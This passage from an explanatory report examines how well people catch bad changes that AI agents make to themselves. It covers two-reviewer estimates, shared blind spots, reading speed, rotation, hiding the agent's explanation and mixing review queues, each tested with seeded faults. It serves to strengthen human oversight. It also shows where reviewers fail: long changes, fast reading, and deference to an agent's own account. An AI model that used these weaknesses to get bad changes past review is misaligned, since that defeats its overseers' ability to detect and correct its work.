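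The calculation assumes that a reviewer is no more likely to find a fault the other found than one the other missed. In practice, some faults are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are 20 bad changes. Both reviewers always catch the 10 obvious ones, but each has only a 20% chance of catching each of the other 10. On average, each reviewer finds 12, with about 10.4 in common. The estimate is then about 14, which is six too low. The calculation also leaves out faults that neither reviewer can recognise, so two reviewers could agree almost perfectly while many bad changes go undetected.

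People tend to miss the same things. Chen and Howe cite earlier research in which, if one searcher missed a rare target, the other usually did too. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51% of them on average, and a majority vote of seven people missed even more. A vote makes things worse when most of the voters are wrong. With two reviewers, it is safer to take a second look at any change that either of them rejects.

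Reviewers with different expertise, such as a security engineer and somebody who knows the agent's job, might share fewer blind spots. They may also disagree about what counts as bad. A third person should settle those disagreements before the team uses the formula, because a false alarm by one reviewer raises n₁ or n₂ but not the overlap, which makes the estimate too high.

With a fixed number of reviews, having two people read each change halves the number of changes reviewed, so fewer bad ones are caught. Reviewers with a 70% catch rate who read 100 flagged changes once would catch 10.5 of the 15 bad ones. If two people both read the same 50 of those changes, and their mistakes were independent, they would together catch 91% of the 7.5 bad ones among them, or about 6.8. Double review therefore makes most sense for changes that could do serious harm. It is a very slow way to measure the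 catch rate in a random sample, since 50 changes read twice would include only one bad change every two weeks.

### Reading more slowly

The usual advice on how fast to read code comes from a study that ended in 2006 at the technology company Cisco. According to an article on CMCrossroads, 50 developers did 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code over ten months. Reviewers found fewer defects per line when a review covered more than 200 lines or they read quickly. The article recommends reviewing at most 400 lines at once, at no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. At that speed, a reviewer in the running example can read 160 to 200 lines in 24 minutes, and a 600-line change would take three or four times its share of the budget.

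The study has serious weaknesses. Smart Bear, which sold the review software that Cisco used, also analysed the data, and its founder Jason Cohen promoted the results in a book and an interview with Dr. Dobb's. Conley notes that the defect records were not considered wholly reliable, so the analysts read the discussions in a random sample of 300 reviews instead. More importantly, nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Large changes may have had fewer defects per line because more of the code was routine, and reviewers may have read simple code faster.

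The article also recommends stopping after an hour, but it derives this from its other two limits, which are at most 400 lines at a time and at most 400 lines an hour. That doesn't show that reviewers' attention fails after an hour, although the article says other studies support a limit of 60 to 90 minutes. A team could still start with these limits and use seeds to find out whether its own reviewers miss more in long changes or late in a session.

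### Rotation and runs of approvals

Yu and colleagues found that approvals of agents' code rose with experience. They recommend rotating reviewers and taking a second look at long runs of approvals, but they tested neither. Rotation could reduce boredom, but a new reviewer has to learn how the agent works and where it tends to go wrong. Airport screeners commonly change position about every 20 minutes, which interrupts the monotony without taking them off the job.

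Whether a run of approvals is suspicious depends on the queue. In the running example, reviewers of a random sample approve all 100 changes in almost half of weeks, so a run that long doesn't show that they are inattentive. In a queue of alarm-flagged changes, 15% of them bad, the chance of approving even 30 in a row is only about 2%. A team could check for such runs in the flagged queue and use seeds to test how carefully people read the random sample.

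Mitchell and colleagues also propose measuring reading times, since a reviewer who spends no longer on complicated changes than on simple ones may not be reading closely. But reviewers who know their reading time is measured can leave a change open while doing something else.

### Hiding the agent's explanation

An agent usually describes its change and the reason for it. Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, because people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it first. This suggests the practice would help, but the paper doesn't test it on people who review agents.

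In about 15% of the reviews in the Cisco data, the author of the code had added notes for the reviewers, who then found hardly any defects. The authors might have noticed and fixed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes might have led reviewers to check only what the author mentioned. The analysts read 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes or raised problems elsewhere. This is weak evidence about what the reviewers overlooked, since the discussions don't show defects that nobody mentioned.

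A team can get both benefits by having the agent explain its change, which may help the agent find its own errors, and showing the reviewer the explanation only after a first verdict. The reviewer still needs to know what the change was supposed to do, and reading the explanation afterwards takes extra time. Giving reviewers half of the seeds with an explanation and half without would show whether hiding the explanation is worth the trouble.

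### Does the choice of changes affect attention?

If people miss a smaller share of faults when faults are common, reviewers should catch a larger share of bad changes in a risk-weighted or alarm-flagged queue than in a random one.

Nobody seems to have tested this on people who review code or an agent's changes to itself. The closest test is a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, in which 290 people labelled images of blood cells on a commercial app and competed for small prizes. Two-thirds of the images needed labels, and 20% of these showed cancerous cells. The other third had known answers, and participants got immediate feedback on them. Some participants saw cancerous cells in 20% of the known images, and others saw them in 50%.

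When the share was 20%, people missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the images that needed labels and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the others. When the share was 50%, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, even though the images that needed labels were no different. What people find in one part of a queue can therefore affect how they judge the rest.

The experiment changed the known images but not how the others were selected. Its lower rate of 20% was still far above the 1% of a random queue, and judging a picture of a cell is much quicker than reading a change to an agent. The experiment supports the idea that a higher share of faults in the queue makes reviewers less likely to miss them, but it can't be used to estimate by how much.

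If the effect carries over, a team should mix its random and high-risk reviews. With reviews split evenly between high-risk and low-risk changes, the 50 low-risk changes read on their own would contain a bad one only about every seven weeks, so reviewers may stop looking carefully. If they were mixed with the 50 high-risk changes, about 4% of the queue would be bad. Making ten of the 100 reviews seeds would raise that to about 14%.

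Mixing helps only if reviewers don't know which group a change comes from, since a "low-risk" label could make them relax. But the reason for an alarm can help a reviewer find the fault, so the team could reveal it after the first verdict, along with the label and the agent's explanation, and let the reviewer look again.

A team could test whether risk-weighting the queue changes how many seeds reviewers catch by putting similar seeds into a random queue and a risk-weighted one, then comparing the catch rates. It would need about 290 seeds in each queue to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 70% and 80%. At ten seeds a week across both queues, that would take more than a year.
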